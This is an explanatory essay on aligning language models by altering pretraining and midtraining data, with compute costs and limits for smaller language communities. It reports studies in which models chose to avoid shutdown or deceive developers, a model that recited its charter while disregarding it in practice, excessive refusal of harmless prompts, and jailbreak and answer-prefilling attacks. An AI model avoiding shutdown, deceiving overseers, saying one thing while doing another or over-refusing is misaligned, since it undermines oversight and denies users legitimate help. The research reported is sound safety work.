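# The cost of aligning language models through their pretraining data, and what it means for smaller language communities

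## What data-stage alignment is and what it needs

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its habits come from that text, including the ones people would call values, such as what it will help with, whom it insults, and how it chooses between conflicting duties. Data-stage alignment is the attempt to shape those values by changing the text a model first learns from, before anyone trains it as an assistant.

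Most experiments so far use English web pages, which an existing model, usually from the United States or China, labels and rewrites. Smaller language communities have little digital text, little public money for AI, or both, but they would need the same computing power and the same kind of existing model.

### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses nearly all of the text. The developer assembles a pretraining corpus, often trillions of tokens, and trains the model to predict each next token. After each prediction, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the right token a little more likely next time. The result is a base model, which Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) call an extremely powerful auto-complete tool in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. It will continue a recipe, a prayer or a threat equally easily, because the corpus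 contained all of them.

Midtraining is the last stretch of pretraining, when the developer switches to selected text such as cleaner documents, mathematics and code. Its length varies, so a proposal to align a model "in midtraining" can mean very different amounts of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically shorter than the first and longer than the second. The survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), describes it as several phases in which developers improve the data, change the learning schedule and lengthen the passages a model can take in at once. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues followed 500 billion tokens of pretraining with 50 billion of midtraining, roughly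 the final 10%. Olmo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, which is under 2% (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example dialogues, then on pairs of answers in which one is better, and often adds reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 answer pairs. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens over two passes, compared with 550 billion in the earlier stages.

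Developers usually teach a model its values in this last stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a typical example. The developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the corpus, then taught the model its principles in a separate round of safety training. Aydin and colleagues regard this order as a historical accident. Early models were so limited that everyone worked on capability first, and the training procedure was already in place by the time values seemed urgent.

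The complaint against post-training is that its effects are shallow. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-training uses comparatively little data and often changes the parameters only modestly, so later training on something harmless, such as school mathematics, can wear the safety away. Aligning a model earlier does not guarantee that the alignment will last, either. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a small dose of contrary examples in later training overrode motivations instilled in midtraining.

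### One web page under four methods

Suppose a web crawler picks up this (invented) post from a village forum:

> The dog from the next farm has killed two more of our hens. I went to the council and they did nothing, as usual. In my grandfather's day you put something in a piece of liver and threw it over the fence, and nobody asked. Does anyone remember what they used?

The post's writer wants to poison a dog, but the post also contains ordinary knowledge about hens, councils and grandfathers, in the everyday language that is scarcest in a small corpus. A developer can handle such a post in four ways. Most versions of these use a teacher model, which is an existing model that labels, annotates, rewrites or generates training text. The new model trained on this text is the student.

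**Filtering** removes documents that a classifier or word list marks as unwanted. The teacher reads the post and writes only a score and perhaps a reason. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, score documents from 0 (safe) to 5. Our post might get a 3 for cruelty to animals, and a cut-off at 3 would remove all of it, including what it says about hens. To avoid running a large teacher over every page, they had GPT-4 label 10,000 examples and trained a small classifier on the labels. For each document, they kept the higher of the classifier's score and a mid-sized language model's score, which errs towards removal.

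A word list is cruder but needs no teacher. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) was a word list, and it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A list containing "poison" would miss our post, which only mentions "something", and would probably catch a page about avoiding poisonous mushrooms.

Researchers have proposed finer filters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens. In their test case, medical knowledge, this preserves more of the model's harmless abilities than removing whole documents does. In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young (2026) proposes scoring each document against a constitution (a written list of values and rules), training a model on the documents that pass, and using that model to filter the corpus again. Young gives a convergence proof but no experiments.

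**Annotation** leaves the document as it is and inserts a label or a short comment. The label can be a bare warning tag: Maini and colleagues insert one into harmful passages, and when the finished model writes, a search procedure steers it away from continuations that make the tag likely. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, go further. Their teacher gets a constitution and part of a web page, and writes a reflection in the first person, 53 tokens long on average, citing the articles that apply. Placed after the third sentence of our post, it might run:

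> I understand the anger about the hens. But poisoned bait would kill the dog slowly, and a child could pick it up. I would go back to the council with photographs.

The insertion point is random, and the teacher sees only the text before it. If it had come after the first sentence, the teacher would have known only about two dead hens and found nothing to object to. The student trains on the post and the reflection together, so it learns how people on village forums talk and how the voice that will later become the assistant responds to them.

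**Rewriting** replaces the document with a version in the teacher's words. Maini and colleagues used a small Llama model with twelve different prompts, for formats from podcasts to classroom lectures. In one of their published examples, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons, and turned those in turn into educational articles. Our post might come back as:

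> Farmers sometimes lose hens to a neighbour's dog. In the past, some left out poisoned meat, which is cruel and illegal and endangers children and wildlife. Farmers can instead record each attack and report it to the local authority.

The teacher's version keeps most of the information but drops the grandfather and the grumble about the council. It also adds a legal claim that may not hold where the author lives. These changes would matter little for one page in English, but in a language with few pages, the teacher's prose could become a noticeable part of the text the student learns the language from.

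**Adding new documents** leaves the post alone, and the teacher never reads it. It reads a specification instead, which describes a situation and the conduct the developer wants, and writes documents in which that conduct occurs. Tice and colleagues started from questions about how an AI system should act in high-stakes situations, such as whether to deceive its developers. For each question their teachers produced about 2,800 documents in which an AI chose well, dressed as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts or science fiction. Brought down to the farm, one of them might read:

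> The farmer said the cooperative's AI system would not name a poison. It helped him write to the council instead, and on Tuesday the council fined the dog's owner.

Baines and colleagues build their midtraining text in much the same way and mix it half and half with ordinary documents.

Projects combine these methods freely. The pipeline of Maini and colleagues filters, rewrites, tags and adds within a single corpus.

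### From preference scores to "model raising"

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small models, of 124 million parameters, on text graded by an automatic scorer, with three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal data, and writing tidy Python code. The scorer gives each segment of text x, a sentence or a line of code, a score R(x). The method that did best overall puts a "good" marker before the segment if R(x) reaches a threshold t, and a "bad" marker otherwise. Training then proceeds as usual. When somebody uses the model, the text starts with the "good" marker, and the model continues with text like the segments marked good. This lets the model learn from the bad text without being set up to imitate it.

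They compared this with filtering, which discards every document whose average score falls below t. They objected that language models are already short of good text, so discarding more makes them less capable. This objection is stronger for smaller languages. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024), who introduced the term "native alignment" in *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*, concluded that developers can discard unsuitable text in a language that has plenty, but should rewrite and keep it in Arabic.

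Later names include "safety pretraining" and "alignment pretraining". The most ambitious is "model raising", from an essay Aydin and colleagues published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2026. They want a commitment to values from the first training token. The corpus would become the experience of a single "I", so that *Moby Dick* would open with this "I" saying that it is reading *Moby Dick* today. Lessons would run from simple to complex, and facts would often come from a teacher or a grandfather who cares about them. Aydin and colleagues report no experiments and offer the essay as food for thought. Minder and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the essay, have since tested a modest version with their reflections. They found that starting at the beginning of pretraining instilled values better than starting near the end.

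Aydin and colleagues concede that somebody must choose the values before training begins, and that the corpus is too large for people to rewrite by hand, so existing models would have to do it. They envision this teacher model passing on its knowledge together with the values it acquired in its own post-training, almost as if it were "reborn" in a sturdier form. This appeals to a laboratory that trusts its own teacher, but a community using somebody else's teacher has reason to worry that its model will inherit that teacher's values.

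### Compute, text and a competent teacher

Three inputs can run short. The first is compute, which is needed both for the teacher to process or produce the text and for the developer to train the student on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as often the most compute- and data-intensive stage of building a model, and says that experiments in curating the data can be expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback. A developer may discover a badly worded clause in a constitution only after the training run. Shang and colleagues note that the benefit ordinarily stays in the one model trained this way, although their own work looks for ways to transfer it.

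A cheaper option for a community is to download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and continue training it on altered text. The community cannot change the data the model has already learned from, so it is in effect working in midtraining, and any limits of that stage apply.

The second input is text. Of the four methods, filtering removes some of it, annotation and rewriting keep most of its content, and adding documents produces more of it in the teacher's style.

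The third input is a teacher competent in the language. Filtering only requires the teacher to understand what it reads, and speakers can compile a word list without a teacher. The other methods, except bare labels, need a teacher that can write the language. Teachers also learn languages from text, much of it from the same web, so where there is little text to train a student on, there was probably little to train the teacher on. Scarce text is a reason to rewrite documents instead of discarding them, but rewriting depends heavily on the teacher's command of the language, which the same scarcity puts in doubt.

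Smaller language communities run into these shortages in different combinations, and it helps to keep three kinds apart.

Some language communities have many speakers but little web text. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria, Niger and beyond, but much of what they publish online is in English or French. Such a community has plenty of people who could write new text or check a teacher model's output, but it lacks compute and the money to organise these people.

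Other languages have few speakers but the support of a rich state. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, and Iceland's government treats the language as a public responsibility. The government can rent compute, pay editors and digitise archives, but it can do little to increase the number of people who write in Icelandic, so text stays limited whatever the budget.

A third kind has few speakers and neither of these advantages. Shipibo-Konibo, spoken by some tens of thousands of people in the Peruvian Amazon, has very little digital text and no wealthy government behind it. A model that handled it would almost certainly learn most of what it knows from Spanish and English. The own-language slice, the part of the corpus in Shipibo-Konibo, would be very small. Even if its speakers carefully filtered, annotated or rewrote every page of that slice, the model would still absorb whatever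 values are in the rest of the corpus.

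## How much of the corpus has to be changed

Published experiments have altered from a thousandth of the training text to all of it, and the size of the change predicts the result poorly. The cost depends on how much text a model has to process, how much it has to generate, and whether the model being trained must be trained on the altered text from the start of pretraining. The timing probably matters most to a community that can only afford to continue training someone else's open-weight model, because it needs methods that work late in training.

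### How much the teacher reads and writes

At one extreme, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) annotate the whole corpus in *Beyond Safe Data*, using a method they call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split every document into passages of up to about 100 words and insert a small classifier's verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an "Unsafe" verdict they add an end-of-text token, so the model being trained learns to stop there.

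Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, start from a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, and leave its pretraining corpus unchanged. They train the model further on two or three thousand synthetic documents that present concern for animals as something competent institutions and helpful AI systems naturally have. The documents contain no instructions to care about animals.

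| Project | What a model had to read | What the teacher wrote | When the student saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 600 billion tokens, to score them | 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages, plus refusals and moral lessons | Throughout pretraining |
| Li and colleagues | All 100 billion tokens | A verdict of a word or two per passage | Throughout, and in post-training |
| Minder and colleagues | 500 billion tokens to score; parts of about 10% of documents to comment on | 2.7 billion tokens (0.55%) | Throughout, only near the end, or both |
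| Tice and colleagues | None of the corpus | 5.5 billion tokens (about 1%), or 0.5 billion (about 0.1%) in the late versions | Throughout, or only near the end |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | None of the corpus | About 5 million tokens | After pretraining |

The 10% in the third row understates how much text had to be screened. Minder and colleagues comment on every document that scores 3 or more for harm, which comes to 5.5% of the tokens, and on an equal amount of harmless text. To find the harmful documents, they had to run a classifier on all 500 million documents.

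The reflections on the harmless half of the documents seem to be needed, even though omitting them would save money. In smaller runs, when Minder and colleagues restricted the reflections to only harmful or only harmless documents, the model followed its constitution less well and gave in to more attacks. With cheaper kinds of comment (third-person reflections or plain summaries), the model followed its constitution little better than one trained on unaltered text.

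### What the headline numbers measure

Maini and colleagues report that safety pretraining cut attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, from 38.8% to 8.4%. They measured both figures after training each model as an assistant, with safety examples, and then training it a little further on school mathematics.

Maini and colleagues show that the ordinary model complied with only 1.6% of the harmful requests before the mathematics training, so there was very little to reduce. The safety-pretrained model complied with 0.7%. After the training, the figures were 38.8% and 23.0%. The rest of the drop comes from SafeBeam, the search procedure that steers the model away from its warning tag. Someone who downloads the weights can leave SafeBeam out, so 23.0% is the better figure for an open-weight release.

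Some kinds of altered text helped more than others. When the team trained only on documents with the safest score, attack success rose to 43.8%, worse than with the raw web. Adding rewritten versions of the mildly and moderately harmful documents lowered it to 33.6%. Adding refusal dialogues made from the worst documents lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 23.0%. The rewriting produced 100 billion tokens and reduced attack success by about ten percentage points. The refusals reduced it by another eight and a half points and drew on a much smaller set of documents, so they probably helped more for the amount of material used. However, the team added the types of data in one fixed order, and a different order might have changed how much each appeared to help.

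Aligning a model through its pretraining data may make it refuse too many harmless requests, but the evidence is mixed. Maini and colleagues acknowledge a modest effect in their introduction, but their test on 300 harmless requests that sound suspicious shows no increase. Minder and colleagues found that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for the variants they had trained. When they applied their own post-training to its base model, over-refusal dropped to 17.3% and attack success rose. Much of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from the post-training dialogues, which a community could adjust without changing the corpus.

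Tice and colleagues instead measure how often a model chooses a misaligned action. Each of their 4,174 questions describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, one of which is tempting and misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown or deceiving its developers. Their unaltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the tokens, lowered the rate to 9%. Removing the 9.3% of pretraining data that a word-list filter flagged as talk about AI lowered it only to 31%.

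These rates come from the 2,671 questions for which the team had generated matching documents, so the model had been trained on stories about the situations in the test. On the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%, and to 22% with the filter. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, although these questions have the same format and general subject as the others. The difference also remained after post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the added documents chose badly in 9% of cases and the unaltered model in 34%.

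### Why removing text is a weak tool

Filtering made Maini and colleagues' model easier to attack, but it made Tice and colleagues' model better behaved. Maini and colleagues explain their result by saying that a model that has never read about cruelty or fraud may fail to recognise a request for help with them. Tice and colleagues instead removed text about scheming AI systems, which left their model with fewer examples of scheming to imitate when a prompt tells it that it is an AI.

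Even if a filter removed every harmful text, a model could still put harmful answers together from harmless parts. Li and colleagues tested this in a toy world of invented drugs and their effects, described in simple sentences. The model is allowed to read that drug B leads to heart failure, since a patient might need to know, but it should not tell anyone which drug to use to cause heart failure. The team removed every sentence that went from a harmful effect to the drug that causes it, trained a model of 135 million parameters on the rest, and taught it to refuse such requests. They then attacked the model by writing the first word or so of its answer, which worked 30.6% of the time. After further training on harmless examples, 43.2% of the harmful requests succeeded.

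Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both attack success rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting the dangerous sentences with a warning did worse than filtering them, at 43.0% and 62.0%. With verdicts inserted after each passage, the attacks succeeded 7.6% and 2.2% of the time, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%.

The comparison is a little unfair to rewriting, because the toy world used a fixed template, a crude substitute for what a capable teacher model can do with a real web page. The filtering result is harder to dismiss. It also bears directly on smaller languages, where losing more than a quarter of a model's accuracy would further reduce already limited knowledge.

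### The dispute about starting early

Tice and colleagues concluded that developers can wait until late in training to add the documents. They trained one model with these documents throughout and another with them only at the very end, in an extra billion tokens of training, half of which came from the documents. After post-training, the first model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. The second model also kept slightly more of its general ability and needed about a tenth as many documents, and the developer could have started from an existing base model.

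Minder and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for values. They compared models of 3 billion parameters trained on the same 500 billion tokens, with the same reflections and the same post-training. For one model, the team included the reflections throughout pretraining. For the other, it introduced them only near the end, by repeating the annotated documents and training the model only on the reflections.

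The late model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, as well as the early model or slightly better, but it did worse on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that somebody has faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting the fraud and keeping the drug available. The late model chose the risky option more often than the early one, by 19 percentage points, and did no better than a model with no reflections.

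In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. On the harder questions about the constitution, it was about 7 points in the small version and 14 in the large one. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that small experiments underestimate the value of starting early. They may be right, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger version increased both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

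In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied only when they introduced the altered text from Maini and colleagues. They started at the beginning of a run of 600 billion tokens, after 20% of it, or after 60%, and trained the model only on safe documents until then. With ordinary sampling, the models that started after 20% or 60% were usually the safest. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best in most tests, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag means. Models that started earlier also saw more altered text in total, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate, but more text did not reliably make a model safer.

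Sam and colleagues measured resistance to harmful requests and did not test values in dilemmas. On that narrower question, they roughly agree with Minder and colleagues that a developer does not need to change the corpus from the start of pretraining. A developer who began after 60% of pretraining would avoid more than half of the rewriting.

What remains is the disagreement about choices in difficult situations, and there are several candidates for an explanation.

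Model size explains little. Tice and colleagues found that starting early gave an advantage of only two points, although their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on slightly more text. If the advantage simply grew with model size, it should have been large.

The number of documents also cannot explain why Minder and colleagues found a larger gap than Tice and colleagues did. The early model of Tice and colleagues was trained on about eleven times as many documents as the late one, which should have widened their gap, whereas Minder and colleagues kept the number of reflections the same.

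How closely the test resembles the training text looks like a more promising explanation. Tice and colleagues wrote documents about AI systems facing temptation and then asked the model questions about the same subject. Minder and colleagues wrote comments on ordinary web pages and then tested the model on dilemmas that neither the comments nor the post-training had targeted. Perhaps text added late in training is enough to teach a model what to do in situations like those in the text, while a habit that carries over to unfamiliar situations takes longer to form.

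Two other experiments fit this reading. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a trial of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The team gave one copy of the model 340 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI, another the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third no stories. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with no safety examples. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though less than in the original study. In realistic conversations, the copies given good and bad stories mostly scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy given none. When the models worked as agents on longer tasks, they showed no clear difference on average. OpenAI suggests that the stories may mainly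 have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

Baines and colleagues found something similar with a charter of seven rules for assigning crews to trading runs. All seven appeared in the midtraining documents, but the later examples demonstrated only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the team's largest model (about 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. When the team also removed worked examples of these two rules from the midtraining documents, leaving only descriptions, the benefit shrank further.

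Post-training may have hidden an early advantage in the work of Tice and colleagues. Minder and colleagues found that their early model did better on the dilemmas only if the post-training dialogues came from the same teacher, with the same constitution and first-person voice. With ordinary dialogues, most of the benefit did not appear. They call this "persona binding", meaning that the assistant has to take on the character described in the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues used a standard public set of dialogues, so anything their early model had learned beyond the late one may not have affected its behaviour.

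These last two explanations could both be true. The obvious test would use Minder and colleagues' dilemmas to score models trained on Tice and colleagues' documents, and would also train models of several sizes on the reflections and then the standard dialogues. Until someone does that, the case for starting at the first token rests mainly on one well-controlled experiment with a single pair of model sizes. A community that spent most of its budget on this approach would be relying on little evidence.

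Starting late does not always reduce how much the teacher has to write, either. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the late model needed exactly as many reflections as the early one. The saving came from not having to pretrain a new model.

### What later training undoes

A community that adapts a model to its own language will keep training it on textbooks, court records or whatever else it can find. Each round of training can weaken what the model learned from the altered text.

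To test this, Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Attack success on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting early gave no clear protection. Every model also got worse on values, but the ones that started early still did better than the others. Mixing in just 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training brought attack success back to about 2%, and the models recovered most of what they had lost on values.

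In the ship experiment, a small amount of contrary text was enough to make a model disregard its charter in most test cases where the charter and profit conflicted. Baines and colleagues midtrained their largest model on 190 million tokens of charter documents and mixed text, then trained it on 8,192 practice assignments in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. The model followed the charter in 90% of the conflicting test cases. When the team changed 164 of the practice assignments (2%) to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation the model still recited the charter and said it preferred rules to profit, so a developer who only talked to it would not have noticed the change.

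The experiment used an invented world with simple choices, and most conditions had one training run. But real post-training data is messy, and 2% of a translated dialogue set could plausibly conflict with the values a community has written down.

In the animal study, Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested two models on 26 questions about the treatment of animals. The model trained on the synthetic documents scored 77%, and the model trained on questions and answers with the same message scored 40%. They then trained both on ordinary dialogues unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 the advantage had disappeared, with scores of 52.2% and 51.7%.

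The comparison was uneven because the first model had learned from about 5.1 million tokens on the subject and the second from about 0.2 million. The choice of model to write the documents also mattered. With identical templates, documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, and documents by two other models led to 37.3% and 38.4%, though from one training run each. In a separate comparison, models trained on the animal documents also became more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mention, and this effect did last through the later dialogues.

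Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their result conflicts with that of Tice and colleagues, whose effects survived post-training. They suspect the order of training, since they had added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. Order cannot fully explain the difference, because in another of their experiments they started from the base model, and ordinary dialogues still greatly reduced its compassion. The number of tokens seems at least as likely a cause, since Tice and colleagues used about a hundred times as many, even in their late versions.

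Alignment is harder to preserve against deliberate tampering. After Li and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model on harmful answers, it still complied with only 7% of harmful requests, while the ordinary model and the released model of Maini and colleagues both rose above 75%. But this result depends on the developer keeping control of the model, because the developer adds about 30 examples from the model's original post-training to the customer's data and prompts the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without these two precautions, compliance rose from 7% to 79.5% after training on harmful answers, and from zero to 20.75% after harmless further training. A community that publishes its weights, as many would want to, gives up both precautions.

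### Whether post-training alone would do

Post-training is enough to make a model refuse plainly worded harmful requests. After safety training, Maini and colleagues' ordinary model complied with 1.6% of them, and the rate was close to zero for every model that Li and colleagues tested. A community mainly worried about such requests can largely address that worry with a few thousand good dialogues in its own language, as long as it mixes some of them into every later round of training.

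Altering the pretraining text gives some extra protection when people actively try to break the model. Li and colleagues' full method caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for a cheaper version that introduced the verdicts only in post-training. Training on harmful answers quickly removed this behavior from the cheaper version. But that version improved fast as the models grew, up to 4 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. They suggest that for larger models, treating only a later part of the corpus may be enough.

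The effect of post-training is least established for values. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in their post-training from none to 60%. Attack success fell sharply with the first few per cent and then levelled off. Choices in the dilemmas hardly changed, and the models that had seen the reflections during pretraining did better at every share. All the models, including those pretrained on unaltered text, were post-trained on the same dialogues containing the same first-person reflections, so the comparison is fair to post-training of this kind.

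The comparison by Tice and colleagues is less fair. Only a small part of their post-training dialogues concerned safety, and that part dealt mostly with misuse and toxic language, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. Better-chosen dialogues might have narrowed the gap between 34% and 9%.

In 2026, Anthropic tested post-training that did aim at the right target. Its researchers trained models on 41 million tokens of documents that discuss how the model should behave and why, then on 1,250 to 80,000 examples of good conduct. However many examples they used, models trained on both the documents and the examples misbehaved less in agent tasks than models trained on the examples alone. This supports doing a small amount of midtraining, which costs a tiny fraction of what changing a pretraining corpus does.

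There is also evidence that post-training can achieve more than its critics claim. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained a model at OpenAI by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved across dozens of tests, including some outside the areas it had trained on, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure. Some values may not need training at all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, surveyed 106 models and found that a prompt is enough to shift some of their values, while others shift only when the parameters change. They recommend finding out which values a prompt can shift before paying for a more intensive method.

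So a community with little money has good reason to begin with post-training, add some midtraining if it can, and change the full corpus only if it cares a great deal about how the model behaves in unforeseen situations. Even then, it would be relying on results from models much smaller than those in everyday use. The models that teams pretrained themselves had 135 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Only the studies of late intervention used larger models, and their results were more discouraging.

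The pretraining teams also trained and tested their models in English, which Tice and colleagues list among their limitations. They leave for future work the question of whether a model needs a fixed share of documents about good conduct or a fixed quantity. If it needs a fixed share of 1%, a corpus of 10 billion tokens needs 100 million tokens of them. If it needs a fixed quantity, the 5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues added during pretraining would equal half of that corpus, and the teacher would have to write fifty times as much.

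## What published projects have spent

The amount of text a teacher model generates is a poor guide to how much computing it takes. The reflections that Minder and colleagues inserted make up about half a per cent of their corpus, yet generating them took twice as much computing as pretraining the model that learned from them. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used about the same amount of computing in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* to turn web pages into 486 billion tokens of new text, almost as much as that entire corpus.

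Most teams report their computing in GPU-hours, each of which is one hour of work by one AI chip. These projects mostly used Nvidia's H100 or the closely related GH200. Some teams instead count operations, which are individual multiplications and additions. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same job, as the figures for filtering show.

### Filtering

*Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt to keep a model from learning biology that a weapon-maker would need. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers, and 6,178 of these terms went onto a word list. In the two-stage version of the filter, any document with two or more listed terms went to a small classifier, which determined whether it was removed. About 92% of the documents had fewer than two listed terms and skipped the classifier.

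To work out what share of the total this took, the team estimated the operations needed for training as

C = 8.32 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (6.86 billion) and D the number of training tokens (550 billion). The usual factor is 6. Theirs was higher mainly because they saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. The formula gives 3.14 × 10²² operations. Building and running the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰, which is 0.83% of that.

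Filtering looks less trivial when measured in GPU-hours. The run took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 H100s. If it used all of them throughout, that is 2,880 GPU-hours, or about 18% of the 15,632 that training took. At the speed the chips reached in training, they could have done all the counted filtering operations in about 130 GPU-hours. Much of the remaining time presumably went on work that the operation count leaves out, such as searching documents for the listed terms, which runs on ordinary processors. A team that ran the search on cheap machines and rented GPUs only for the classifier could probably get much closer to 130 GPU-hours.

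About two thirds of the filter's operations went into preparing it, when the large Llama model generated and labelled examples to train the classifier. This preparation takes as many operations for a small corpus as for a large one, so a community with little text should not expect filtering to stay below 1%.

Preparation costs nothing extra if somebody has already published a suitable classifier. Minder and colleagues used the one Maini and colleagues had released to score 1.15 trillion tokens in 579 GPU-hours. They then pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion of those tokens. A proportional share of the scoring time is about 250 GPU-hours, or 4% of the GPU-hours used for pretraining.

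The classifier was cheap but inaccurate. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 check 975 documents from the worst category, and it put 2.7% of them in the same category and rated 61% as harmless. The classifier typically mislabeled source code, safety data sheets and records of who owns a web address. Of the documents with a score of 3, the lowest score that counted as harmful, 85% got a lower score on the second reading. The team accepted these errors because a false alarm only added a reflection to a harmless page. A developer who used the same scores to delete documents would lose a lot of harmless text.

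### Annotation

Writing the reflections took 13,012 GPU-hours for 51.4 million documents, compared with about 6,300 to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter student on all 500 billion tokens.

The average reflection is 53 tokens long, but the teacher model had to read and write many more tokens to produce it. For each document, it read long instructions and up to 1,920 tokens of text, then wrote an analysis and reflections in more than one voice. The main runs used only the first-person version.

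Generating text is also slow. A model reads many prompt tokens at once but writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory again for each one, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The chips reached only 5% to 15% of their theoretical speed while generating reflections, compared with about 40% in training. A cost estimate based only on the number of operations would therefore make annotation look several times cheaper than it is.

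The reflections cost the same whatever the size of the student model trained on them. A student ten times as large would take roughly ten times as long to train on the same corpus, so the reflections would cost about a fifth as much as training instead of twice as much. Smaller communities will probably train small models, for which changing the data is most expensive relative to training.

In the same project, generating the post-training dialogues took about 160 GPU-hours, roughly an eightieth of what the reflections took. The final stage of the late version took about 1,900 GPU-hours, much of it for processing empty padding that a better implementation would avoid. A community that starts from someone else's base model would still need to run this stage and generate the reflections, but would not need the 6,300 GPU-hours.

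### Choosing a teacher

Before the main run, Minder and colleagues estimated how many GPU-hours each of about ten candidate teachers would need. They ran each one briefly on machines with four GH200 chips, measured how many documents it processed per second, and extrapolated to 102 million documents, because they were then planning a corpus twice as large as the final one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needed the fewest, about 10,800 GPU-hours. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would have needed 1.7 million, nearly 160 times as many.

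Total parameter count does not explain the ranking. The model they eventually chose, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has less than a third as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b but cost about twice as much to run. All three models are mixtures of experts, so they use only some of their parameters for each token. The number of these active parameters matters more for speed. The Qwen model has about 3 billion, gpt-oss-120b about 5 billion and Kimi K2.5 about 32 billion.

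Even the difference in active parameters leaves most of the gap unexplained, since Kimi K2.5 has only about six times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Part of the remaining gap comes from memory, which has to hold all of a model's parameters even if the model uses few of them at a time. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which fill many chips. Gpt-oss-120b fits on one, so a machine with four chips can run four independent copies.

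The same model could need nearly three times as many GPU-hours depending on how the team set it up. GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller Chinese model, dropped from 68,400 GPU-hours to 28,900 when the team ran four copies of it instead of splitting one across four chips. The larger GLM-4.5-Air dropped from 89,900 to 32,000, mainly because the team stored its parameters in 8 bits rather than 16. The estimate for the Qwen model fell from 37,500 to 26,600 after similar adjustments, and then to 21,900 with a revised prompt and better use of memory. The actual run used about 18% more GPU-hours per document than the last estimate.

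Long answers also cost more, because each extra token requires fetching the parameters again. The candidates tended to write at length about harmless pages until the team limited them to one short sentence for each.

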